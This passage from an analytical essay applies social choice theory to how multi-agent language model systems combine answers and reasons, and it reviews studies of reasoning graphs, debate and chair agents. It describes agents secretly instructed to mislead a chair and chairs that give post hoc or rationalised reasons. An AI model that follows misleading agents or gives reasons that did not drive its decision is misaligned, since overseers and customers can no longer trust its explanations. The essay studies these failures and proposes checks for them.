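This would allow members of a medical panel to disagree about a lot. If all eight samples agree that the patient's kidneys are failing and that the drug harms failing kidneys, they need not agree on the chemistry. The rationale still passes the three tests, because the tests cover only the premises that settle the decision under the agreed rule. If panels also had to agree on every underlying premise, most of them, human or artificial, could not give a shared reason for their decisions.

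But Sunstein's judges do share an explanation, though a shallow one. If each sample cites a different danger and denies the dangers the others cite, the samples disagree at the level where his account expects agreement. His account therefore doesn't support a panel that shares only the answer. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) also describes agreements on abstract formulas, such as freedom of speech, among people who disagree about particular cases. A panel could likewise accept one clinical guideline but disagree about what it requires for this patient, in which case the guideline alone would not explain the panel's answer.

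Sunstein values these agreements partly because they bring social stability and let people with different convictions show each other respect. Neither benefit does much to justify leaving the reasons unexamined when eight samples from one model agree on a diagnosis. A diagnosis is also correct or incorrect, so disagreement about the reasons for it is evidence about whether it is right. Sometimes that evidence is reassuring, as when two people get the same number by different methods. Someone has to compare the reasons to tell whether they are reassuringly different or in conflict.

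### Reasoning Consensus: a graph of weighted steps

Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Consensus*, do this with twelve attempts at each question, three from each of four small open models. The models work separately and do not see each other's attempts. The system then merges their reasoning in four stages:

1. A larger language model turns each attempt into a graph. Its nodes are the steps of the reasoning, such as facts, inferences and a conclusion, and its arrows run from premises to whatever they support.
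2. The system groups steps from different attempts that make the same claim. It first compares them numerically and then asks the larger model to confirm each match.
3. Every step receives a weight. For a fact, this is the share of attempts that state it. For any other step, it is the share of attempts that state it, multiplied by the average weight of its best-supported set of premises.
4. The answer with the greatest weight wins. Following the best-supported premises back from that answer produces the rationale.

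An answer with fewer votes can therefore win. Suppose seven of twelve attempts reach A from premises with an average weight of 0.3, and the other five reach B from premises with an average weight of 0.6. A scores 7/12 × 0.3 = 0.175 and B scores 5/12 × 0.6 = 0.25.

Parulekar and colleagues tested the method on 1,619 questions about tax law, science, medicine, short stories and formal logic. It answered 69.4% correctly, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote among the same twelve attempts. Two systems in which models read each other's answers scored 69.5% and 70.3%. On the 190 medical questions, the method scored 69.6%, the vote 67.7%, and the other two systems 72.6% and 73.3%. The method helped most when the vote was tied, where it was right 49.4% of the time, compared with 40.9% for a random choice. It used about four times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as voting.

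The better argument for the method is that it makes the reasoning faster to check. Eighteen graduate students tried to find the main reason for an answer and the point where rival answers diverged. They did about equally well with the graphs, the twelve raw attempts and a debate transcript, but they needed a median of only 3.4 minutes per question with the graphs, compared with 4.4 with the transcript and 5.1 with the raw attempts.

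The method is only partly a premise-based procedure. Support for the premises affects the answer, but so do the votes for the answer itself, and the system doesn't deduce the answer from premises that the panel has accepted. The method violates independence, since the score of an answer depends on the other steps in the attempts. In principle it also violates pairwise neutrality, because every extra step multiplies the weight by another fraction. If seven attempts share a line of five steps and five attempts share a separate line of three, the weights are (7/12)⁵ ≈ 0.068 and (5/12)³ ≈ 0.072, so the smaller group wins, though it would lose if the two groups swapped arguments. Parulekar and colleagues report that rival answers differed little in depth on average.

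Committees usually give up independence to gain consistency, but this method does not guarantee consistency either. One question asked about the heart of a newborn with an abdominal wall defect. The system correctly answered that the heart was normal, against a seven-to-five majority, but its rationale was contradictory. The rationale identified the defect as an omphalocele, as six attempts had, and then drew a conclusion about gastroschisis, a different defect.

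The merged rationale can also be one that no model gave. In a puzzle about assigning three people to two tasks, the votes were five, five and two, and the system picked the correct answer. The steps of the system's rationale came from all four models, and no single attempt contained every step. One of the steps appeared in attempts that included two votes for a different answer. *Arizona v. Fulminante* had the same feature, but a majority supported each premise in that case, which the graph does not require. In another example, all twelve attempts agreed on where a character would look for a lost object, but the best-supported rationale included a step that only two of them had stated.

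Finally, the method can penalise an answer when the attempts that reach it give many different reasons. In one logic question, seven attempts correctly answered "uncertain" and five answered "true". The seven conclusions were worded so differently that the system matched only three of them. It matched four of the five for "true", so it answered "true".

### AgentAuditor: a tree of agreements and divergences

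AgentAuditor also compares individual steps, but it chooses between the agents' lines of reasoning instead of combining them. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) usually have three agents work on a question for three rounds, then use AgentAuditor in place of the final vote.

The system splits each agent's reasoning into steps and adds them to a tree, one agent at a time. If a step is similar enough to one already on the current branch, it shares that step's node; otherwise, it starts a new branch. At each fork, a model called the auditor receives the problem, the steps before the fork, the next few steps on each branch and the number of agents whose reasoning follows it. The auditor chooses a branch by checking the facts, logic, assumptions and the problem's constraints, and continues until it reaches an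 answer. It can also keep more than one branch open in case an early choice was wrong.

In one example, six friends each eat six slices of cheese pizza and four of pepperoni. A cheese pizza has twelve slices and a pepperoni pizza has eight. One agent adds the two kinds of slices together before converting them into pizzas, and another counts an extra eater named Kate. The auditor rejects each of these branches at the point where its mistake appears and keeps the third, whose answer of three pizzas of each kind is correct.

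Yang and colleagues trained the auditor on pairs of branches, one leading to a right answer and one to a wrong one, and balanced the examples so that it could not simply follow the majority. They tested it with four existing systems for coordinating agents, on two sets of competition mathematics problems, one set of school mathematics problems and one set of general knowledge questions. Average accuracy was 2.7 to 3.6 percentage points higher than with majority voting. A model that judged the complete reasoning did no better than voting on average. On the school mathematics problems, AgentAuditor chose the right answer 65% of the time when the majority was wrong but another agent was right, and 97% of the time when the majority was right. The gains were smaller with a stronger model, at 0.4 to 0.7 points on the school problems.

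This method is closer to letting one member decide, with the auditor choosing the member for each case, than to a premise-based procedure, because the agents never vote on a premise. It gives up independence, since the answer depends on the steps that led to it, and deliberately gives up pairwise neutrality. If two agents are wrong and one is right, a good auditor sides with the one who is right, and it should switch sides if the two camps exchange their answers and reasoning.

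Dietrich and List count pairwise neutrality among the conditions that are hardest to give up, but the condition is less attractive when somebody can check the reasoning. However, the auditor's errors and quirks then affect the result. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the order of the branches, the auditor changed 11.9% of its decisions on one set of factual questions and 6.1% on another, although its overall accuracy hardly changed.

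The tree also prevents the system from combining steps from different agents into a rationale that no agent held. A new branch begins only where an agent's reasoning differs from the existing branches, so every complete path to an answer belongs to at least one agent. This holds only if the system matches steps correctly. When Parulekar and colleagues matched steps by numerical similarity alone, their system sometimes merged calculations that used different numbers, and its accuracy fell from 69.9% to 67.5%. AgentAuditor relies on similarity alone, so a path may contain a step that differs from the one its agent took. Even a correctly matched path may represent only one agent out of three, and then a majority of the panel does not support the rationale.

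### ARGORA: removing one argument at a time

*ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph that includes objections as well as support. Several expert agents propose answers, and further arguments support or attack each one. A coordinating model gives every argument a starting score between 0 and 1. A formula then works from the outermost arguments inwards, raising the scores of well-supported arguments and lowering those of strongly attacked ones. The answer with the highest final score wins.

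ARGORA can then disconnect one argument and recalculate the scores. If the answer's strength is σ with the argument and σ′ without it, the argument's influence is σ − σ′. This is an operative test for single premises, and it takes little compute because the models don't have to generate new answers. For the same reason, it shows only what the argument contributed to the calculation, not whether the experts would have changed their minds without it.

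ARGORA, using three experts based on GPT-4o mini, scored 88.2% on a test of common misconceptions, compared with 82.6% for the best baseline. On MedQA it scored 81.2%, while a simple majority vote of three samples scored 82.2%.

In ARGORA, arguments determine the winning answer, but the experts do not vote on those arguments. The method violates independence, and it also violates anonymity if the coordinating model counts as a member of the committee, because that model sets all the scores. Arguments from several experts can support the same answer, so the full case for it may again be one that no expert held.

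Another feature of ARGORA makes the rationale harder to trust, for very little gain in accuracy. The coordinating model also judges the answers separately, without seeing the graph. If it is confident enough in a different answer, ARGORA looks for a connection whose removal would make that answer win, and may adopt the altered graph. This resembles the presidents who first decided to act and then deduced that the other country had weapons. The feature changed accuracy by half a percentage point or less on every test in the default setting.

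### What merging can do for a unanimous panel

None of the three methods would have corrected the pneumonia answer. Reasoning Consensus gave the same answer as the vote whenever all twelve attempts agreed. AgentAuditor leaves unanimous answers unchanged, even though they were right only 37.6% of the time on MuSiQue. ARGORA cannot change an answer that all its experts share.

After a unanimous vote, a hospital could still use a merged graph to collect the reasons the samples gave, then ask all eight samples about each reason.

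## Agents that debate until they agree: whether discussion produces a shared reason

The samples on the medical panel worked separately, so somebody else had to compare their reasons afterwards. Agents in a debate read each other's reasons before they decide, and may settle on a shared reason themselves. If they reach identical judgment sets, the doctrinal paradox cannot arise. But a committee can avoid the paradox with much less agreement, and agents can agree without having found a good reason.

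### How members can differ without contradiction

Majority voting produces consistent judgments whenever the members' opinions meet a condition that List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, calls unidimensional alignment. The condition holds if the members can be arranged in a line so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side and those who reject it are all on the other. The order of the members must be the same for every proposition, but the dividing point can differ.

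Suppose five agents judge the broken vase, and line up by how readily they believe the customer.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Agent D | Agent E | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vase arrived damaged | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects | accepts, 4–1 |
| The customer reported it in time | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects, 3–2 |
| The shop owes a refund | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects, 3–2 |

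The majority's judgments always match those of Agent C, the middle agent in the line. The agents who accept a proposition always form an unbroken block at one end. That block includes Agent C exactly when it has three or more agents, which is a majority. Agent C's judgments are consistent, so the committee's are too. If a committee has an even number of members, it accepts whatever both middle members accept and reaches no judgment where they differ.

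The shop can tell this customer that it owes no refund because the complaint was late. This reason entails the decision, a majority of the agents accept it, and the shop would have paid if Agent C had found the complaint timely. At least one agent also holds all of the committee's judgments, whereas no justice in *Arizona v. Fulminante* held all of the Court's.

The contract case does not meet the condition. A judge who is alone in accepting or rejecting a proposition must be at one end of the line. Judge 1 alone accepts liability, Judge 2 alone rejects the breach, and Judge 3 alone rejects the contract, so all three would have to be at an end, and a line has only two ends.

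List proves that when opinions are aligned, majority voting is the only rule that satisfies anonymity and systematicity and gives consistent, deductively closed judgments that are complete apart from ties. This result gives up universal domain, since it doesn't cover every combination of opinions. Alignment is also stricter than consistency requires. If three agents accept both premises, one accepts only the damage and one accepts only the date, the agents can't be ordered along a line as alignment requires, but the majority judgments are still consistent, accepting both premises and the refund.

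### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

Few real organisations decide purely by consensus, and the Quakers are the standard example of one that does (List, *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, 2017). Alignment seems a more realistic aim for a discussion. *Two Concepts of Agreement* (List, 2002) distinguishes substantive agreement, which means having the same opinions, from meta-level agreement, which means seeing the issue in terms of the same dimension. The shop's agents might agree that the case turns on how far to trust the customer, and that the damage is easier to believe than the date, while still trusting the customer to different degrees. Each agent then has a place on a scale of trust and each proposition has a threshold on that scale, so their judgments are aligned.

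Some evidence suggests that discussion does this for people, although it concerns preferences rather than judgments. List, Luskin and colleagues, in *Deliberation, single-peakedness, and the possibility of meaningful democracy*, used Deliberative Polls, in which randomly chosen people answer a survey, discuss the subject for a weekend and answer again. The discussions brought people's rankings closer to a pattern in which the options lie along one line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. According to a working-paper version of the study, this was not just a side effect of people agreeing more, since agreement did not generally increase.

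It may still be unrealistic to expect agents to find a common dimension. Ottonelli and Porello, in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, argue that the conditions for such agreement, taken together, are highly demanding and leave little room for pluralism. *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (2026) likewise argues that there is no reason to expect alignment where disagreement has several sources.

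This is a serious problem in the vase case. The photograph is evidence about the damage and the email is evidence about the date, so an agent can reasonably doubt one and trust the other. If discussion persuaded the agents that both questions depended only on whether they trusted the customer, it would remove the risk of a contradiction by hiding a real difference between the questions. Alignment is more plausible when one attitude, such as general caution, affects all of an agent's answers.

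### Polite discussions with little effect on reasoning

*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) is perhaps the closest test of this hope with models. It covers 1,980 runs, each with five agents and one of 12 topics that human citizens' assemblies had discussed, including climate policy and healthcare. The agents ran on models such as GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In a survey at the start and end of each run, they rated statements about the topic and ranked possible policies. In 1,320 runs they held a two-round discussion between the surveys. The other 660 runs had no discussion and showed how much the agents' answers varied without it.

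The main measure, the Deliberative Reason Index, shows whether members who share reasons also share conclusions:

index = 1 − 2 × the average of |r(statements) − r(policies)|

For each pair of members, r(statements) is the correlation between their ratings of the statements, and r(policies) is the correlation between their policy rankings. If these correlations were 0.7 and 0.6 for every pair, the index would be 0.8. Members can score highly while disagreeing about what to do if they disagree about the reasons to a similar degree.

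When the prompt spelled out the norms of good deliberation, discussion raised the index by about 0.029, compared with 0.099 in the human assemblies. The 95% confidence interval for the difference from the survey-only runs was −0.004 to 0.076, so discussion may have had no effect. The largest gain, about 0.24, was on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. The index fell on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala. Yet the models' discussions scored almost as high as those of a human comparison group, 2.94 versus 2.98, on a four-point scale that rewards respect and justification.

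The agents may have gained little because they differed little to begin with. Their initial survey answers were about a third as far apart as those of human participants. Discussion moved the agents' answers slightly further apart, while people's answers moved closer together.

Flechtner tried to correct this in a pilot of 60 discussions by giving each agent a set of values drawn from real participants' answers. The agents then began further apart than people do, but the index still did not improve. They came to agree more about the statements but not about the policies. Flechtner infers that models tend to change their reasons to match their preferences, but a better match should have raised the index. A simpler explanation is that the agents accepted more of each other's reasons without letting them affect their conclusions. If so, the newly shared reasons were probably not operative.

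### Facts that disappear during discussion

A committee can also come to share a reason because its members stop mentioning the facts that count against it. Wan, Wu and colleagues (*The Deliberative Illusion*, 2026) tracked this in 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news stories. They broke the background of each case into short factual statements and labelled a fact critical if leaving it out could change the judgment. Agents based on GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 or Qwen 3.5 each received some of the facts and an initial position, yes or no, and then discussed the case for three rounds.

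Before the discussion, the agents' statements together contained almost all the critical facts. By the third round, between 22% and 72% of these facts had disappeared from every agent's statement, depending on the model, the type of case and who could read whose messages. Some of this loss comes from restating a view several times. GPT-4.1 agents lost 19% of the critical facts when they restated their views of the news stories without reading each other's, compared with 68% in a full discussion.

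As on the medical panel, an agent may still accept a fact it does not mention. The omission matters if other agents needed the fact, or if the committee builds its explanation from the last round. Wan and colleagues asked GPT-5 whether the surviving facts would give a misleading picture of the case. For the facts that at least one agent still mentioned, the answer was yes in 64.5% of the moral cases and 58.4% of the news cases. For the facts that all the agents mentioned, it was yes in about 90% or more. This last figure was just as high after the first round, so the common ground was narrow from the start.

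Wan and colleagues gave a group of agents uncontroversial moral cases that a single model had judged correctly with all the facts. After discussion, the group's final judgment was wrong in 19.2% of them. Lost facts may not explain all of these errors, because agents in this framework start with an assigned position as well as partial information. The groups also tended to drift back to the answer their underlying model gave when asked directly, and their final majority matched that answer in 59% to 76% of cases.

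Changing the agents' personalities did little to preserve facts. Agents told to be stubborn kept their different positions but lost about as many facts. Mixing GPT, Gemini and Qwen helped more. In the news cases, 60% of the critical facts survived with this mixture, compared with 36% for a mixture of GPT versions.

### Debate compared with a plain vote

Debate could still be worth its risks if it made decisions more accurate. To test this, researchers have to compare debate with a vote that uses the same number of model responses, because adding responses improves accuracy even if no agent reads another's work. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) made this comparison for 23 small open models in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*. In the debates, three agents answered in each of three rounds and then voted. In the comparison, the same model answered nine times independently, and the most common answer won.

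| Questions | One agent | Debate | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic knowledge | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Average | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% |

Debate beat a single agent but not the vote, and used 3.4 times as many tokens. Other comparisons had similar results. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites one in which debate scored 1.3 points higher at equal computing time, a difference within the margin of uncertainty.

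Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, offer a mathematical explanation. They model an agent's belief as a tally of marks for each possible answer. Suppose an agent has ten marks, six of them for the right answer, so it gives that answer with probability 0.6. It then reads five answers from agents with the same belief and adds a mark for each. On average three of the five are right, and the agent's expected belief in the right answer becomes

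(6 + 3) / (10 + 5) = 0.6,

the same as before. A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is called a martingale. Individual debates can go well or badly, but in this model discussion does not improve the agents' beliefs on average, and all the benefit comes from the vote.

The proof assumes that agents count each other's answers and ignore the arguments for them, so it shows only that this kind of deference is useless, not discussion in general. Real agents sometimes do more than count answers. Ferreira and colleagues found that more answers changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong, but agents that simply joined the majority would produce the same pattern if the majority was usually right. Stronger evidence is that teams of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, and teams of identical models overturned 42.9%. Almost all the benefit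 came from the first exchange of answers, so long debates seem to use more computation and create more chances to lose facts for little gain.

How the debate ends also affects the results. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) had agents based on an older model, Llama 3, discuss questions and then either vote or continue until enough of them agreed. Seeking agreement was 2.8 points better on average for knowledge questions, and voting was 13.2 points better for reasoning questions.

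### When only discussion can supply the reason

In all of those comparisons, every agent received the same question. The case for discussion is much stronger when each agent has information that the others lack.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) gave four agents such a problem in *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks*. A village has to evacuate to West City over a bridge, to East Town through a tunnel, or to North Hill. A mudslide has blocked the road to North Hill, but there are walking trails. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that the truck has reported a fire blocking all traffic. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so the villagers should walk to North Hill.

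Voting on the premises without discussion would fail here because only one agent in four has any evidence for each decisive fact. The committee can have a supported reason for choosing North Hill only if the agents share what they know.

Across three problems of this kind, an average of 1.1% of GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly before the discussion and 20.0% afterwards, but a single agent with all the facts was right 43.3% of the time. Discussion among agents that began with all the facts raised that figure to 68.9%. On the North Hill problem, only 3.3% of the agents with partial information were right after talking. Li and colleagues did not tell these agents that their information differed, so they had no particular reason to ask each other for missing facts. When every agent can read the whole file, it is simpler to give it to all of them.

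Discussion can also help agents that have the same information but reason badly with it. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) gave three agents logic puzzles in which they had to work out whether each character was a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either. The agents discussed the characters one at a time and then voted on each role separately. The share of puzzles solved rose from 17% to 69% with four characters and from 3% to 36% with eight. The researchers did not compare these results with a larger number of independent answers, but voting alone cannot explain the improvement, since the average agent's own score also rose from 35% to 77% on the four-character puzzles.

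These puzzles can produce a discursive dilemma. The agents know that there is exactly one spy, but if each agent suspects a different character, a majority will vote that each character is not the spy, and the committee will conclude that there is no spy. Discussion can prevent this by getting the agents to agree on one suspect, provided that they follow the better argument and not just the larger group.

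In the experiment, agents that responded rationally to the arguments, as another model assessed them, were right more than 90% of the time. But agents that began on the side of a wrong majority often stayed there. Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself in 34.4% of such cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6% with one set of teammates.

### What kind of agreement the tests can detect

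Suppose the shop's three agents start with the votes from the original vase case and debate until Agent 3 accepts that the complaint was made in time. All three now accept both premises and support the refund, but whether they have a good shared reason depends on what changed Agent 3's mind.

Perhaps another agent pointed to an email from the customer dated the twentieth day, and Agent 3 checked it. Agreement reached by weighing evidence in this way can pass all three tests. The premises entail the refund, the committee accepts them, and the agents would have refused if the email had been dated later.

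Suppose the file also contains a note that the email was about a different order. Agent 3 mentioned the note in the first round, nobody repeated it, and by the third round all the agents relied on the email. Their rationale is still consistent, supported and even operative, because the tests cover only what the committee accepts, not what it has stopped considering. Losing evidence makes the rationale fail a test only when the agents also lose a premise that the rule requires, as they would if their final explanation mentioned the damage but not the date. To catch the other cases, somebody has to compare the final explanation with the file or the agents' first statements.

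Agent 3 might instead have deferred to the other two. If it deferred only on the date and then reasoned from that premise, as Justice Kennedy did with the confession, the rationale can pass all three tests. If several agents in a larger committee adopt the conclusion but keep their own views of the premises, the rationale may lack support, as it did on the medical panel. If they also rewrite their premises to fit the conclusion, the rationale looks consistent and supported but may not be operative.

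The shop could check for this by changing the date in Agent 3's copy of the file to one clearly too late, while leaving the other agents' messages unchanged. If Agent 3 still voted for the refund, the date was probably not its reason, unless it had found the others' evidence more convincing than its own file. Cutting those messages down to their verdicts would help to separate these explanations.

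The shop can also make deference less likely. Kaesberg and colleagues describe a setting in which agents share their reasoning but not their final answers, so no agent can simply join the majority. To keep evidence from being lost, Wan and colleagues suggest a shared ledger of facts and a check before the agents settle on a decision. The note about the other order would stay in the ledger even if no agent mentioned it again, and the agents would have to address it before agreeing to pay.

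## A chair that writes the reasons: whose rationale it is

Agents can finish a debate without writing down a common reason. Many systems have a chair read the agents' answers and write both the decision and the explanation. The explanation usually reads well because a single model wrote it, but it may give the chair's reasons rather than the committee's.

*Towards Responsible and Explainable AI Agents with Consensus-Driven Reasoning* (Bandara, Hewa and colleagues, 2025) presents a design of this kind as a way to make AI decisions explainable. Several models receive the same prompt and material, and answer without seeing each other's work. The system keeps their answers word for word and passes them to a "reasoning agent", together with the original material and any policy rules. This agent, which acts as the chair, compares the answers, looks for conflicts and unsupported claims, and writes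 the final output as the "sole decision authority".

Bandara and colleagues say that the chair makes the system responsible, and that the preserved answers make it explainable by showing where the models agreed and differed. They criticise other systems for relying on explanations from the same model that made the decision. But their chair also both decides and explains, so the criticism applies to it too.

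The preserved answers also explain a decision only to the extent that they contain reasons. In one example, a patient has flashbacks from an accident and avoids driving and loud noises. The prompt tells each model to return only the name of a disorder and its code. Two models answer post-traumatic stress disorder and the third answers "Unknown". The chair agrees with the first two, and its diagnosis is correct, but it has to supply all the reasoning itself. It also considers acute stress disorder, which occurs within a month of the trauma, and notes that the conversation gives no time frame, but still settles on the majority's diagnosis. The chair guesses that the model that disagreed may be "more cautious", but nobody can check this against a one-word answer.

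In two other examples, the preserved answers reveal mistakes in the chair's account:

- Two models labelled a radio signal "SSVT" followed by a misspelt "unknown", and a third labelled it "unknown". The chair reported that one of the first two had simply answered "SSVT", and found a tentative majority for that label.
- Three models looked for gum inflammation in a photograph, but only one reported on the lower jaw. The chair described this as "model disagreement" and called the findings for that jaw less reliable, although the other two models had not contradicted them. It sensibly asked for a second look. The reference observation put the worst inflammation in the lower jaw.

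The answers are therefore worth keeping, because readers can use them to catch such errors. But Bandara and colleagues do not test whether the chair's stated reasons determined its decisions.

### What kind of rule a chair follows

A chair that always adopts one member's judgments, or ignores all the members, gains consistency by giving up anonymity. If the chair ignores the members, the shop could remove them without changing any refund, and the explanation can only be the chair's.

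Most chairs are supposed to combine the answers. Bandara and colleagues tell theirs to prefer claims that several models support. Such a chair gives up independence, as the premise-based procedure does. But that procedure uses only premises with majority support, while a chair can take one premise from one agent and another from a different agent. Bandara and colleagues write that their podcast chair keeps only information that the drafts consistently support. Yet its prompt allows a fact from a single draft if nothing contradicts it, and the final script mentions videos of arrests that appear in only one of the three drafts.

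A more basic difference is that a chair reads the members' prose, while an aggregation rule depends only on their judgment sets. A chair can therefore reach different decisions for two committees with identical judgments because an agent in one of them wrote more. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* tested this with a chair, five other agents and questions whose text contained the answer. One of the five argued for a wrong answer. When its argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs, the accuracy of a chair based on Qwen2.5 14B fell by about ten percentage points.

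### The same letter in two cases

Suppose the shop adds a chair to its refund committee. The committee must still accept whatever most of the three agents accept, and the chair is supposed to apply the refund policy and write to the customer.

| | The vase arrived damaged | The customer reported it in time | The shop owes a refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Agent 2 | rejects | accepts | rejects |
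| Agent 3 | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Majority | rejects, 2–1 | rejects, 2–1 | rejects, 3–0 |
| Chair | accepts | accepts | accepts |

The chair finds Agent 1 convincing about the damage and Agent 2 convincing about the date. It writes, "Your photograph shows that the vase arrived broken, and your email shows that you told us within thirty days, so we are refunding you." The premises entail the refund, and the chair can trace each one to an agent's report. But the rationale is not supported, because a majority rejects each premise. It is not operative for the committee either, since the customer got the refund even though the committee had rejected the premises. It may be operative for the chair, which would have refused the refund if it had thought the vase was intact.

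The chair could be right. If only Agent 1 saw the photograph and only Agent 2 saw the email, the chair was the first to see the whole case. The shop could change its rule so that the chair's findings count as the committee's, which would support the same letter. But every premise the chair accepts would then be supported, so passing the test would not show what the other three agents accepted, and the shop should not tell the customer that a panel of agents found the vase broken.

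Now suppose all three agents accept both premises, and the chair sends the same letter. This time the rationale is consistent and supported. But the file describes the customer as a "gold member", and the chair pays gold members whatever the agents report. If the agents had found the complaint late, the chair would have paid anyway and written a different letter. The rationale is therefore not operative, even for the chair, although the customer would see nothing wrong with it.

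Irrelevant labels can influence real models in a similar way. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had models judge pairs of summaries, one by a language model and one by an older type of program. They kept the summaries the same but hid the labels showing which was which, displayed them correctly, swapped them, or replaced them with official-looking badges that carried no information. When swapping the labels left the verdict unchanged, they compared the explanations to see whether the judge had adjusted its reasons to fit the labels. They report substantial rationalization in response to both labels and badges.

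### How chairs respond to misleading agents

The main experiments in *Social Dynamics* varied how many of the five other agents had secret instructions to argue for the same wrong answer. The table gives the chair's accuracy on questions about race and ethnicity where the right answer was "unknown" because the text did not contain enough information.

| Misleading agents out of five | GPT-4o as chair | o4-mini as chair |
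|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 1 | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| 2 | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| 3 | 88.2% | 66.8% |
| 4 | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| 5 | 23.7% | 27.8% |

When three of the five agents were told to mislead, a majority vote would have been wrong every time if they followed their instructions. Both chairs did much better, so they were not simply counting answers. But GPT-4o was right 98.2% of the time when it answered alone and only 23.7% after reading five misleading answers. The reasoning model o4-mini was no safer overall. These are older models, and agents told to mislead are a harsh test, but the samples on the medical panel were sometimes unanimously wrong even without misleading agents.

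In a few follow-up cases, the researchers asked the chair to explain its answer, using Qwen2.5 models and questions whose text contained the answer. One chair sided with three misleading agents against two honest ones and wrote that it had followed "the majority of the responses". That may well be what caused its decision, but it is a poor justification when the answer is in the text. Another chair adopted the view of a single agent that had argued at length that there was too little information, and repeated that agent's exact phrasing. This explanation sounds more like a judgment about the evidence. But if the length of the argument persuaded the chair, its stated reason did not cause its decision, and a single example cannot show whether that happened.

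### Reasons that come after the decision

A language model writes from beginning to end, so if the required format puts the answer before the reason, the written reason cannot have influenced the answer, although the model may have reasoned beforehand. The five agents in *Social Dynamics* had to give the answer first. Asking for the reason first at least allows it to affect the answer.

The surrounding software can also separate a decision from its explanation. In Magistrali and Shani's *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026), agents decided whether to escalate or dismiss security alerts. A model wrote an answer and a one-sentence rationale, but the software chose the action by drawing at random from the probabilities the model gave to the two actions, not by using the written answer. In the runs where agents could read each other's rationales, 27.2% of 92,874 decisions contradicted the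 rationale written with them. The software discarded those rationales. The model wrote a new one to fit the action drawn for 11.0% of all decisions, leaving 16.2% with none.

The 27.2% comes from this sampling method and one small Llama model, and the agents were equals rather than chairs, so it doesn't measure how often models misreport their reasons in general. The replacement rationales are more worrying for anyone who reads explanations. Magistrali and Shani call them post hoc justifications, but a reader who saw only the final record would see them match the decisions perfectly. A company that rewrites explanations this way should keep the originals.

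An explanation written after a decision can still be true. A judge who forms a view first may find while drafting that the reasons do not hold up, and can then change the vote. The model in this experiment could not change the action, because the software had already fixed it.

Tapwal and colleagues propose that a judge write a short note on each criterion, citing passages from the source, before it scores any summaries. The system then locks the notes, the judge has to score the summaries from them alone, and the scores determine the ranking. They report that this made judges markedly less sensitive to irrelevant labels. A refund chair could likewise record its findings on the damage and the date, and a simple program would then apply the policy to them. The findings would be operative because they would determine the decision. But the chair might already expect to pay a gold member and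 choose its findings accordingly, so it would be better to hide the customer's membership status from the chair until the findings are locked.

### Changing a recorded view and running the chair again

Research on whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer has mostly concerned single agents, as *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) points out in a review of earlier work. With a chair, one useful test is fairly cheap, because the other agents' reports are already on file and only the chair has to run again. For the letter to the gold member, the shop could proceed as follows:

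1. Run the chair 50 times on the original reports and count the refunds.
2. Edit the reports so that all three agents find the complaint late and recommend refusing the refund, then run the chair another 50 times.
3. Reword the original reports without changing their content, and run the chair 50 more times as a control.

Suppose the chair pays 48 times with the original reports, 47 times with the reworded ones and 5 times when the agents find the complaint late. Then the agents' view of the date clearly affected the decision. If the chair instead pays 45 times when they find the complaint late, the fall is six percentage points with a standard error of about five, so it could easily be chance. The shop could then remove the words "gold member" and repeat the test.

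The chair may also read the customer's file, as it does in the design by Bandara and colleagues. If the email in the file is plainly dated the twentieth day, a good chair should distrust three reports that call it late, and its decision would stay the same because it had checked the evidence. The shop therefore needs another set of runs in which it also changes the date in the file. If the chair stops paying only when the file changes, the date is operative but the agents' views of it are not. The rationale then belongs to the chair, and the other agents have contributed nothing to that part of it.

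*What Do Rationales Communicate?* included a similar control when it altered the rationales that one agent passed to another for checking. The second agent judged whether the answer had support. Across three sets of questions, harmless rewording changed that judgment in 1% to 4% of cases, while factual errors changed it in 34% to 55%. When the prompt no longer asked the agent to check the rationale, errors changed the judgment in only 10% to 22% of cases. The answers changed less often than these judgments, so a company that runs this check on a chair should record the decision separately from any statement of how well the evidence supports it.

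The checking agent also missed errors. People who did not know its verdicts reviewed ten altered rationales it had accepted, and either rejected or marked as unclear nine of the ten. A chair could similarly pass an agent's false reason on to a customer.

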